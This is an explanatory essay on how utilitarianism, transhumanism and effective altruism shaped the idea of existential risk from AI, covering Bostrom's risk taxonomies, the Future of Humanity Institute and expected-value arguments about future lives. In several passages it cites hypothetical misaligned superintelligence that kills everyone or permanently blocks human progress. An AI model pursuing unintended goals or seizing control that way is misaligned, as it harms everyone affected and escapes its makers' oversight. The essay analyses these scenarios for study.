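# How utilitarianism, transhumanism and effective altruism shaped the idea of existential risk from AI

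## What is existential risk, and which three movements are said to have shaped the idea?

An existential risk is one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential, a definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2002. The term is now standard in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where it refers to the worry that machines more capable than people could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future. Accounts of the idea's origins usually name three movements. Utilitarianism is a tradition in moral philosophy, more than two centuries old, whose followers judge actions by the total good they do. Transhumanists hold that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits of lifespan, health and intelligence. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good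 with given resources.

### What the term covers

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope and intensity. A risk's scope is personal, local or global, depending on whether it threatens one person, a local group or everybody. Its intensity is endurable if the victims can recover and terminal if they can't. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Among smaller risks, a stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal.

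Bostrom's "terminal" harms include some that people survive, such as a lifetime prison sentence for a single person. A whole species could be in the same position. Suppose one government takes over the world, with surveillance so thorough that no revolt can ever succeed, and most people from then on live badly. Humanity survives, so Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives this case as one reason why a definition in terms of extinction is too narrow. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, calls such a world an "unrecoverable dystopia". Permanence matters a lot here, but Greaves points out that nobody speaking shortly after the takeover could be certain that it would last. If the regime fell after forty years and the world recovered, then on one definition she considers, the takeover would turn out never to have been an existential catastrophe.

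The requirement of permanence also excludes some appalling events, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years. Bostrom calls both "extremely horrible" but classes them as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. He says the same of a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, though it might be terminal for the cities hit. Because the definition doesn't depend on the number of dead, it can include a bloodless takeover but exclude a war that kills tens of millions.

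Extinction risk, the risk that no human beings survive, does not fit entirely within existential risk. Greaves argues that if *Homo sapiens* gave way to descendants of another species, or to artificial minds, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors had the intelligence and the capacity for well-being that make humans matter. Bostrom (2013) goes further in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, suggesting that permanently preventing any such transformation of human nature may itself be an existential catastrophe.

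The disagreement comes from the word "potential". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Nobody can say what would destroy that potential without some view of what humanity should become. One of Bostrom's classes of existential risk covers futures that realise only a small part of what is desirable, and he concedes that we cannot tell which futures belong in it without knowing what is desirable.

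As for "risk", probability in this literature usually means a reasonable degree of belief given the evidence at the time, because events that have never happened have no frequency to measure. For example, some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people involved could not yet rule that out.

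### The movements and the people in them

Broome's *Modern utilitarianism* defines utilitarianism as the view that one should "do whatever will bring about the greatest amount of good". Jeremy Bentham set it out systematically in 1789. He measured good in pleasure and pain, counted everyone's happiness equally, and wanted a test that would expose useless and corrupt laws. Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* (1874) explained the calculation more clearly, defining the greatest happiness as the largest possible surplus of pleasure over pain, with equal amounts of each cancelling out. Philosophers use the term "aggregation" for adding different people's gains and losses into one total.

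Sidgwick also noticed a question that earlier utilitarians had mostly passed over. Should we want more happiness per person, or more happiness in total, even if the extra happiness comes from adding people? A world of ten people with a well-being of 8 each has a higher average than a world of twenty people with 5 each, but a lower total, 80 against 100. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The History of Utilitarianism*, Sidgwick wanted population to grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness was as large as possible. The entry calls this a hybrid of the two standards, but multiplying the number of people by their average happiness gives the total.

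Total utilitarianism, or the total view, is the modern form of that answer: the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, counting everyone who ever lives. Its best-known rival in this debate is the person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Greaves notes that the total view quite naturally implies that early extinction would be enormously bad, while the implications of a person-affecting view are much less clear. On a person-affecting view, people who never come into existence lose nothing through extinction. She adds that some people who doubt that extinction would be so terrible could still regard a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe on that scale.

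Bentham's list of things to measure already included how certain a pleasure is and how many people it reaches. The modern tool for combining such quantities is expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. Say a charity can fund a project that will certainly save 100 people, or another with a 1 per cent chance of saving 20,000 people and a 99 per cent chance of saving nobody. The expected value of the gamble is

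0.01 × 20,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 200 lives,

twice that of the safe project, even though the gamble will almost certainly fail. Someone who maximises expected value takes it. Put all future generations in place of the 20,000, and the probability can shrink a very long way before the safe project wins. One need not be a utilitarian to use expected value (insurers do), but the total view makes the numbers that go into it much bigger.

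Transhumanism is younger and was long more of a subculture than a theory. The biologist Julian Huxley had used the word decades earlier, but the organised movement took shape in 1988, when Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine. In 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute, whose mailing list introduced many people to these ideas. More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense, and his principles included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism". These details come from *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom 2005), a participant's account. Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Bostrom's *Announcement* of 2 February that year gave its aim as "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". Members looked forward to posthumans, beings whose capacities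 far exceed those of present humans, and the 2002 definition of existential risk came from this circle.

Effective altruism first focused on poverty. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill, both philosophers at Oxford, launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. After *The Precipice* came out, the interviewer Andy Fitch put the pledges at over 1.5 billion dollars. The wider movement took its name in 2011. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) reports MacAskill's definition of effective altruism, which involves working out "how to maximize the good with a given unit of resources". This resembles Broome's definition of utilitarianism. One difference is that effective altruists start from whatever resources a person has decided to give, whereas a utilitarian also has to ask how much the person ought to give.

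Longtermism developed within effective altruism. MacAskill and Ord started using the word in 2017, and MacAskill defines it as the view that making the long-term future go better is among the most important moral tasks we face today. Effective altruists can reject this view and, for example, donate only to buy malaria nets. Those who accept it tend to treat existential risks as a top priority, because few other events would change the far future so much.

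The rationalist community has ties to both the transhumanists and the effective altruists. It is a network around the website LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, and its members care about reasoning well and about AI. They share no official moral theory, so a rationalist need not be a utilitarian. The ties to transhumanism are older than the website. Harris lists Yudkowsky with Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the futurists who argued in the 1990s that machines would overtake human intelligence early in this century, and who became associated with transhumanism. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a blog with Yudkowsky before LessWrong existed, had been a regular in the Extropy Institute's circle. Many LessWrong readers later became effective altruists.

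Harris describes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism as "partly overlapping communities", which seems about right. Bostrom is a transhumanist organiser whose work longtermists build on, although his 2013 paper declines to settle which moral theory is correct and assumes for simplicity that lives can be added up. Pearce is a utilitarian and a transhumanist. Ord helped to found effective altruism, worked for years at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, and wrote the best-known recent book on existential risk. The overlap can be very close. Harris found that six of the seven references in a 2011 essay on future suffering by the researcher Brian Tomasik were to people associated with transhumanism or effective altruism. That is only one essay, though, and many transhumanists have no interest in charity, while many effective altruists have no interest in living forever.

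### One hazard, three descriptions

Framing here means choosing what counts as the danger, what is at stake and what should be done about it. The framing of a hazard can change even when the facts about it stay the same.

A misaligned superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field and pursues goals its makers did not intend. In Bostrom's example from 2002, people ask such a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

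One account of why an existential catastrophe would be bad is that it would kill everyone alive, roughly eight billion people. Objecting to those deaths doesn't require a theory of future generations. Cutting the probability of the disaster by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, a figure that a health ministry could compare with the death toll of a pandemic. On this account, delaying AI looks attractive if it lowers the danger, but people now living may die of diseases that a safe AI would have cured.

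Another answer is that all the people who would have lived later never will. The deaths of the eight billion people alive today are then a small part of the loss, and how small depends on how long humanity would have lasted and how far it would have spread. This answer assumes that the absence of future lives is bad in itself, as the total view holds. On that view, a delay of some decades matters very little compared with even a slight gain in safety.

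An existential catastrophe can also be described as humanity failing to reach its potential. This wording is the closest to Bostrom's 2002 definition, and for a transhumanist that potential includes becoming posthuman. Killing people is then only one way to cause such a catastrophe. Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence twice in his paper, first as a cause of extinction and again as a cause of futures in which some form of posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. He also listed a world government that permanently halts technological progress. Someone who thinks in these terms will want people to build superintelligence safely, and will worry if they resolve never to build it.

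For the calculating device the three descriptions agree that something terrible has happened. They come apart in other cases.

| What the superintelligence does | Deaths of everyone alive | Loss of all future lives | Failure to reach potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone; no conscious being follows | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Kills everyone; conscious, flourishing machines follow | Catastrophe | Perhaps no loss, if the machines' lives count | Perhaps no loss, if they are worthy successors |
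| Keeps everyone safe and comfortable, and blocks all further progress for ever | No catastrophe | Depends on how many people live, and how well | Catastrophe |

Most people would probably call the middle case a catastrophe without hesitating. A consistent total utilitarian has to stop and ask about the machines.

### The question in dispute

Critics say the movements produced the concern about AI. In their account, people who already expected a vast posthuman future and were used to adding up lives looked for whatever might threaten that future and settled on superintelligence. They say money and institutions then spread the worry to people who had never heard of Bentham or *Extropy*. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres treat seven such ideologies as a single bundle and coined the acronym TESCREAL for it.

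Many who share the concern say that it follows from the technology, and that a person could reach it without knowing about transhumanism or caring about the distant future. Companies are trying to build machines that outperform people at most kinds of work, nobody has a proven way to give such machines the goals their makers intend, and a mistake could kill people alive today.

Both sides could be right, because the critics are making a claim about history and their opponents are making one about reasons. Members of a small movement can be the first to notice a real danger, but they can also talk one another into an imaginary one, and knowing who they were does not settle which happened. It is also possible that the danger is real and the movements shaped only how people describe it, whether as eight billion deaths, future generations that never exist, or wasted potential.

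## How did transhumanists come to define existential risk?

People had worried about human extinction, and about machines escaping control, for decades before transhumanists took up the subject. Transhumanists added a single category for all the ways humanity could lose its future, and a particular idea of what that future should be.

### Extinction and unruly machines before 2000

The nuclear bomb made extinction a practical worry. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war at between a third and a half. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped shape early American nuclear strategy, was reportedly certain that nuclear war would come and kill everyone. Bostrom repeats both remarks in the notes to his 2002 paper. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell distinguished the deaths of the people alive during a nuclear war from the loss of every generation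 that would have followed them, an argument that did not rely on posthumans or settling space.

Fear of machines has a separate history. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", an artificial workforce destroys its makers. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that people who start a machine they can't easily stop need to be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, could design better ones. Those could design better ones still, and soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes the remark but leaves out Good's proviso that the machine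 must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

By 1965, two mathematicians had described the main parts of the worry about superintelligence: that its abilities might improve at a runaway pace, and that it might pursue a purpose its makers did not intend. No transhumanist movement existed yet.

The Canadian philosopher John Leslie brought many hazards together in *The End of the World* (1996), a book on the science and ethics of human extinction, and put the chance of extinction within five centuries at about 30 per cent. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, reached far more readers in 2000 with an article in *Wired* about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He warned that the products of all three might copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research. Joy was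 not a transhumanist, but he said his unease began when he met the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

Nobody had yet grouped together all the ways humanity could lose its future. Schell wrote about a single cause, and Leslie covered many causes but only one outcome, extinction. Permanent dictatorship and collapse without recovery were subjects for political theory and novels. Considering these outcomes alongside extinction lets people weigh one risk against another, for instance by asking how much surveillance, with its risk of permanent tyranny, they should accept to prevent a man-made plague.

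### From Huxley to Palo Alto

Julian Huxley, a biologist and UNESCO's first director-general, proposed the name "transhumanism" in a 1957 book. He thought humanity as a whole could transcend itself, with "man remaining man" while realising new possibilities of his nature. The passage does not discuss catastrophe or computers.

Max More's Extropians had specific technologies in mind. Their name was a play on "entropy", the natural tendency towards decay, which they hoped to defy by living indefinitely. Several people who later shaped the debate about AI took part in their online community, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, according to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). Many Extropians wanted as little government as possible. James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, calls the Extropy Institute "libertarian"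 in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* and contrasts it with the liberal democratic World Transhumanist Association.

Bostrom and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 partly to get away from the Extropians' politics. Gleiberman (2023) writes in *Effective Altruism*, a hostile history of the movement, that the Extropians' libertarianism and boundless optimism had by then become a liability for members who wanted academics to listen. The same year, in *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) attacked an assumption he found in nearly all political thinking, that wealth, tools and culture may change while human nature stays the same.

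Giving up that assumption makes the future look more hopeful but also less safe. If people may soon redesign themselves and build minds greater than their own, humanity faces a transition that it might get through badly or not at all. In the abstract of his 2002 paper, Bostrom writes that we need to understand how a human society turns into a posthuman one, and in particular where the pitfalls are.

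Bostrom first presented the paper in April 2001 in Palo Alto, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare the world for nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a note on the institute's website, he called the written text a "beefed-up version" of his talk, hoped it might become an institute white paper, and said he had paid particular attention to the destructive uses of nanotechnology. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first in his list of sudden disasters, above nuclear war. Badly programmed superintelligence comes fourth, just below the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off, and runaway global warming comes last of eleven. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion, but few people outside the institute's circle would have started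 with it.

Bostrom's acknowledgements and references also show that his version of the worry about machines came through transhumanists, though the worry had existed outside transhumanism. He thanks Leslie, Joy and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, so he was talking to people outside the movement. But on superintelligence he cites seven works by futurists such as Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge, two of which appeared in transhumanist publications, and then refers the reader to Yudkowsky. He cites neither Wiener nor Good among his 104 references.

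Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. The "singularity" is the point at which self-improving AI brings radical change within a very short time. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible, because he assumed that a mind far more intelligent than ours would also work out what is right. By 2001 he was writing about "Friendly AI", which meant working out how to give such a mind goals that are good for people. Ough describes this as a change from excitement to terror.

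The change was gradual. A 2002 fundraising appeal quoted by Gleiberman still presented the Singularity as a bargain for charitable donors: "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" Yudkowsky's institute was then asking for money to build superintelligence while he was writing about how it might go wrong. He saw no contradiction, because he thought somebody would build it anyway and a careful builder should get there first.

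Gleiberman thinks the turn to safety was largely a strategy. By admitting the dangers of their favourite technologies in advance, she argues, transhumanists made themselves look responsible and protected the project of building them. Hughes did advise the movement in 2002 to stress safety and fairness if it wanted public support. But Bostrom had given his talk and Yudkowsky had published on Friendly AI the year before, so neither was following Hughes's advice. They might have made the same calculation on their own, but the published record doesn't show whether they did. Gleiberman has better evidence in the scope of the concept, because Bostrom also counted a failure to develop the technologies as an existential risk.

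### The 2002 paper, piece by piece

The grid of scope and intensity isn't obviously transhumanist, and insurers sort hazards in much the same way. But Bostrom's explanation of "terminal" is less neutral than it looks. Victims of a terminal harm either die or suffer irreversible damage that radically reduces their potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to". This is easy to apply to someone serving a life sentence, because one can ask the prisoner what she had hoped to do, but humanity has no single aspiration. Calling a harm to the whole species terminal when people survive it requires an account of what the species had the potential to become, which the definition of existential risk doesn't include.

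Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, with names adapted from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and from the title of a book on relativity. In a bang, Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises but realises only a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything we value. Bostrom therefore defines every class except bangs by reference to posthumanity. In a note citing the *Transhumanist FAQ*, he describes posthumanity as a society of highly enhanced beings, with much greater capacities and much longer lives, "that we might one day be able to become".

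Some crunches would alarm anybody, such as a nuclear war whose survivors might never rebuild because earlier generations had used up the coal, oil and ores that are easy to reach. Bostrom also lists "dysgenic" pressures, "technological arrest" and a world government that stops progress for good, for which his example is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. In his 2005 history, he points out that the novel's rulers never use technology to increase anyone's abilities, and that they restrict science in case it upsets the social order. Most readers take the novel in almost the opposite way, as a warning about what technology could do to people.

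Shrieks show Bostrom's transhumanism most clearly. One begins with an "upload", a human mind copied from a brain into a computer. The upload runs faster than a brain and can improve its own design. Each improvement makes the next one easier, and soon a single person has superhuman powers. If that person then prevents everyone else from uploading, the posthuman world reflects the wishes of one egoist. A stranger case concerns people now alive. Bostrom writes that many of us very much want to avoid dying and to have the chance of becoming posthuman. If a desirable future must include most of the present population, then a perfectly smooth transition that takes eighty years would be an existential disaster, since nearly all of us would miss it. In a note he adds that the 150,000 deaths a day at the time would then be part of a disaster already under way. He leaves open whether to accept the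 premise, a question Schell or Leslie would have been unlikely to raise.

The main whimper comes from evolution, and Bostrom argues for it in eleven steps in an appendix. Uploads and machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly and redesign themselves on purpose, so they would evolve far faster than people do. The activities we value, such as play, may not help a mind compete. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends a little on "hobbies" and grows by 9 per cent. After 500 years the hobbyists own about 1 per cent of the total. If property rights hold, only their share shrinks, but if those rights fail, their competitors may wipe them out. Bostrom thinks the remedy may have to be a "singleton", a single agency at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, which could tax groups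 that spend nothing on hobbies. He calls the argument a suggestive narrative and doesn't claim to have proved it.

Badly programmed superintelligence appears both among the bangs, with the machine that turns the solar system into a calculator, and in a single sentence among the shrieks. The difference is hard to pin down. A bang requires the end of Earth-originating intelligent life, but the machine is intelligent and comes from Earth. If a machine can count as life, no bang has happened, even though every human being is dead. A note in the section on crunches raises a similar problem about a superintelligence that merely holds humanity back for ever. This case is a shriek unless the machine is too limited to count as a form of posthumanity, though people's lives might be exactly the same either way. Bostrom was much less worried about the war between humans and robots familiar from films,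 and called its probability extremely small.

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent, and said the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no time limit and showed no calculation. He describes a direct method, which is to add up the probabilities of each disaster and subtract the sum from one to get the chance of success. If bangs came to 15 per cent, crunches to 2, shrieks to 6 and whimpers to 4, the total would be 27 per cent, leaving a 73 per cent chance of success, which here means a good posthuman world. His 25 per cent therefore covers all four kinds of disaster, not only human extinction, although people often quote such figures as estimates of extinction.

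Bostrom also considers indirect evidence, such as the absence of any sign of alien civilisations. Most civilisations may destroy themselves once their technology reaches a certain level. But the improbable step could equally be one we have already passed, such as the first appearance of life, so he concludes that the absence of aliens is little evidence about our own risk. His 25 per cent figure is an explicitly subjective opinion, which he formed after weighing considerations like these. He adds that even a 1 per cent probability would justify serious attention because so much is at stake.

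### From posthumanity to technological maturity

Bostrom revised the scheme in his 2013 paper. He added two adjectives to the definition, so that extinction counts only if it is "premature" and the potential at risk is a potential for "desirable" development. In his finer grid, existential risks are those that combine crushing severity with an effect on all, or almost all, future generations. He also replaced the old classes with four new ones, defined in terms of technological maturity, a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum.

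| 2002 | 2013 |
|---|---|
| Bang: intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly | Human extinction: humanity dies out before technological maturity |
| Crunch: human life goes on but can never become posthuman | Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
| Shriek: posthumanity arrives in a very narrow form | Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way |
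| Whimper: a posthuman civilisation slowly loses what we value | Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them |

The old and new classes match only approximately. Wasteful competition among machine minds, the main "whimper" in 2002, moved to "flawed realisation", and hostile aliens moved to "subsequent ruination". A slow extinction, which fitted none of the old classes, now fits one of the new ones.

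Dropping the word "posthuman" changed what the definitions meant, because posthumanity is a kind of being, whereas technological maturity is a level of capability. A society could master every feasible technology while its members chose in each generation to remain ordinary humans. It would have reached technological maturity, so it would not have stagnated. Whether it counted as a flawed realisation would depend on how much value one thinks its members had passed up. Bostrom also became more cautious in his claims about changing human nature. In 2002, permanently losing the chance to become posthuman was a crunch by definition, but in 2013 he said that permanently ruling out such a change "may" be a catastrophe.

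In other respects, the transhumanist picture remains. Bostrom writes that a technologically mature civilisation could build self-replicating space probes, enhance human biology, emulate brains and create artificial superintelligent minds. Transhumanists hoped for these things in the 1990s, and he now presents them as consequences of maturity. Technological maturity is also used more widely as a reference point than posthumanity was. In 2002, one of the four classes of existential risk made no mention of posthumanity, but in 2013 even extinction counts as premature because it comes before technological maturity.

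Bostrom also specified that "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life rather than one biological species. This definition helps classify the calculator example. A superintelligence that kills every human and then fills the galaxy with machines seems to belong under flawed realisation, where Bostrom puts his example of machines that replace biological intelligence but lack consciousness. If so, the category "human extinction" does not cover every case in which all humans are dead.

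Gleiberman's account would predict this change of vocabulary. The 2002 paper appeared in a transhumanist journal and the 2013 one in *Global Policy*, whose readers might well have been put off by talk of posthumans. But the new term is also more useful, since economists and engineers can discuss productivity and control over nature without first agreeing on what people should become.

### What survives without transhumanism

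Critics sometimes argue that because transhumanists defined existential risk, anyone who uses the term has accepted their hopes. A fair test of this argument is to remove those hopes from the definition and see which parts still make sense.

Bostrom gives several reasons to prevent extinction that have nothing to do with becoming posthuman. We may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. Most people would presumably support prevention on careful reflection. And if a small genocide is wrong and a larger one is no less wrong, killing everyone must be wrong too. He also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases ethics in this area on loyalty to a shared human project that includes the search for knowledge, the arts, a more just society, and the lives of our grandchildren and theirs. Adams rejects the idea that only the total or average quality of life matters, but someone who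 agrees with him still has ample reason to fear an AI that would kill everyone.

Permanent collapse and permanent tyranny also count as existential risks without transhumanist assumptions. People who have never heard of mind uploading can see what is wrong with a few survivors living miserably in a ruined environment, or with a police state that nobody can ever overthrow. They might describe the loss as one of freedom or happiness rather than potential.

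The comfortable plateau is a peaceful, democratic world with about our present technology, which lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. Most people would call that a great success. Under Bostrom's 2002 definitions it is a crunch, and under his 2013 definitions it is permanent stagnation. Anyone who agrees that it is a catastrophe needs a further belief about what its inhabitants missed. Transhumanism provides one, since they never become more than human. Total utilitarianism provides another, because a civilisation that spreads through space could contain vastly more happy people. Adams's project could perhaps continue on the plateau for a very long time, although its scientists might run out of things they can discover.

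Bostrom offers a defence of the wide definition that relies on neither belief. He argues that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, so we should keep our options open and aim for a future in which people are wiser, better coordinated and more capable than we are. Somebody who doubts that posthumanity is desirable could still object to closing it off for ever. But if everyone alive becomes posthuman and cannot go back, the option of an ordinary human future is lost too. Anyone impartially concerned with keeping options open would therefore have to count some successful transitions to posthumanity as losses, and neither of Bostrom's classifications does so automatically.

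The argument from origins therefore works against one part of the concept, the judgement that a good but limited human future would be a catastrophe. It doesn't work against the fear that AI will kill everyone, or that a few people will use it to rule for ever. Transhumanism's influence is easier to see in the choice of examples. Somebody else might have reached the same definition and illustrated it with famine, dictatorship and war, without mentioning uploaded minds.

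### The Future of Humanity Institute

In 2005 Bostrom got an institute for this work, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it funded the institute. The first grant funded a few people for three years. Sandberg was one of the first recruits, and in his early years there he and Bostrom lodged in the moral philosopher Derek Parfit's house.

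The Future of Humanity Institute's first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), a history he admits is not unbiased. Enhancement remained a major focus for a few years while work on catastrophic risks grew alongside it, and in 2008 Yudkowsky spoke at the institute's conference on those risks. By about 2010 the researchers had decided that enhancement would probably matter much less in the coming years than AI and global catastrophes. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, but its chapter on AI kept growing and eventually became *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

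Once the institute had Oxford's name and some money, it dropped most of its work on human enhancement and kept studying the risks. This is some evidence against the claim that talk of safety was a way to win acceptance for enhancement. Gleiberman could reply that superintelligence had always been the more important goal.

Between 2005 and 2016, by Sandberg's figures, 60 per cent of the institute's funding came from Martin's school at Oxford, 20 per cent from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. Effective altruists did not fund this early work, but Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, later became the most important funder and granted £13.3 million in 2018. At its peak the institute had about 40 staff.

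Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told Ough that much of the research was of low quality. She also objected to sorting existential risks into separate categories such as AI, pandemics and climate change, because she thinks the same institutions and incentives increase all of them. Her objection also applies to Bostrom's 2002 lists, where most hazards have their own entry.

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds in 2020. Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy, and reports that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Ough also heard complaints about the institute's own conduct. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member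 of staff, wrote that the institute constantly suffered badly for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, criticised Bostrom's management when resigning in 2021.

In 1996 Bostrom sent a racist email to the Extropians' mailing list. He published it with an apology in January 2023, after learning that Torres was likely to release it. Oxford suspended him and investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom told Ough that the university attributed the institute's closure to a lack of operational capacity and said the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him, and its own statement mentions only a regular review of how best to organise research.

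## How does adding up future lives make extinction the worst of all disasters?

Bostrom's definition separates existential risks from other risks, but it doesn't measure how much worse they are than a famine or a world war. Utilitarians already measured how bad a disaster would be by adding the number of people it would kill to the number who would never be born because of it.

### Sidgwick and Parfit

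In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick argued that the value of a person's happiness does not depend on when they live. When the interests of future people conflict with those of people now alive, a utilitarian should therefore give both equal weight, except that we know less about how our actions will affect future people, or whether they will exist at all. Later in the book, he remarks that if everybody refused to have children, it would be the greatest crime a utilitarian could conceive of. Nobody dies early in this example, so the crime consists entirely in the loss of the happiness that future people would have had.

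In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Bostrom quotes at length, Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, though he thought most people saw it the other way round.

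If we count only deaths, most people are right. With eight billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger one kills another 80 million. Parfit reached his answer by counting what would have come afterwards. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Bostrom supposes that a billion people could live here sustainably throughout that time. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each, which is over a million times the number who die in the smaller war.

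Parfit's ranking assumes that the survivors of the smaller war rebuild. If they had only an even chance of recovering, that war would eliminate half of the expected future, and the two differences would be almost the same size. If the chance were lower, most people's ranking would be correct, though they probably hold it for a different reason.

Parfit expected utilitarians to agree with him because extinction would mean an enormous loss of happiness. He thought people who care little about the sum of happiness but a lot about science, the arts and progress towards a just world would agree too, since all of these may be at an early stage.

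### A second's delay

Bostrom (2003) put much larger figures on the loss in his paper *Astronomical Waste*. He first pointed out that stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the energy, so every second before people settle space, energy that could have supported somebody is lost.

He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10^13 stars. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilisation might get 10^42 computing operations per second from each star, or 10^55 from all of them. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 operations per second, so the civilisation could run 10^38 simulated human minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay loses 10^38 lives.

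Bostrom converts this loss into about 10^29 lives per second. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the figure should be nearer 3 × 10^28, but a factor of three hardly matters here. For readers who doubt that a computer could contain a person, he also estimates the loss in biological humans. If ten billion people lived around each star, there would be 10^23 people at a time, and the loss would still exceed ten trillion lives per second.

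Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should put preventing extinction ahead of settling space sooner, even though settling it a single second earlier would do more good than almost any charity. His reason is that extinction would eliminate the whole future, while a delay would eliminate only a small part of it.

Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and produces the same value, *v*, in each of them. If the probability of reaching it is *p* and we arrive *d* years late, its expected value is

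*p* × *v* × (1,000,000,000 − *d*).

Suppose that a delay raises *p* by one percentage point. If the chance of survival rises from 99 to 100 per cent, the delay is worth accepting up to exactly ten million years. If it rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the limit is nearly twenty million, because humanity was less likely to survive to use the lost years. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years". By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause in building superintelligence would use up one part in a hundred million of the future, and would be worth accepting if it raised the chance of survival by a millionth of a percentage point.

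The value of each year, *v*, cancels out of this comparison, so the 10^29 doesn't affect the choice between speed and safety. Someone who expected ten people around each star instead of ten billion would get the same ten million years. The result depends on the future being long, on later years counting as much as earlier ones, and on the danger not returning once we have survived it. Later critics attack that last assumption. The enormous population matters when we compare preventing extinction with a different kind of good, such as curing malaria.

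For "standard utilitarians", Bostrom concludes, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

### Maxipok

Bostrom had turned this priority into a rule in 2002, a year before he published the arithmetic. The rule, which he called maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster.

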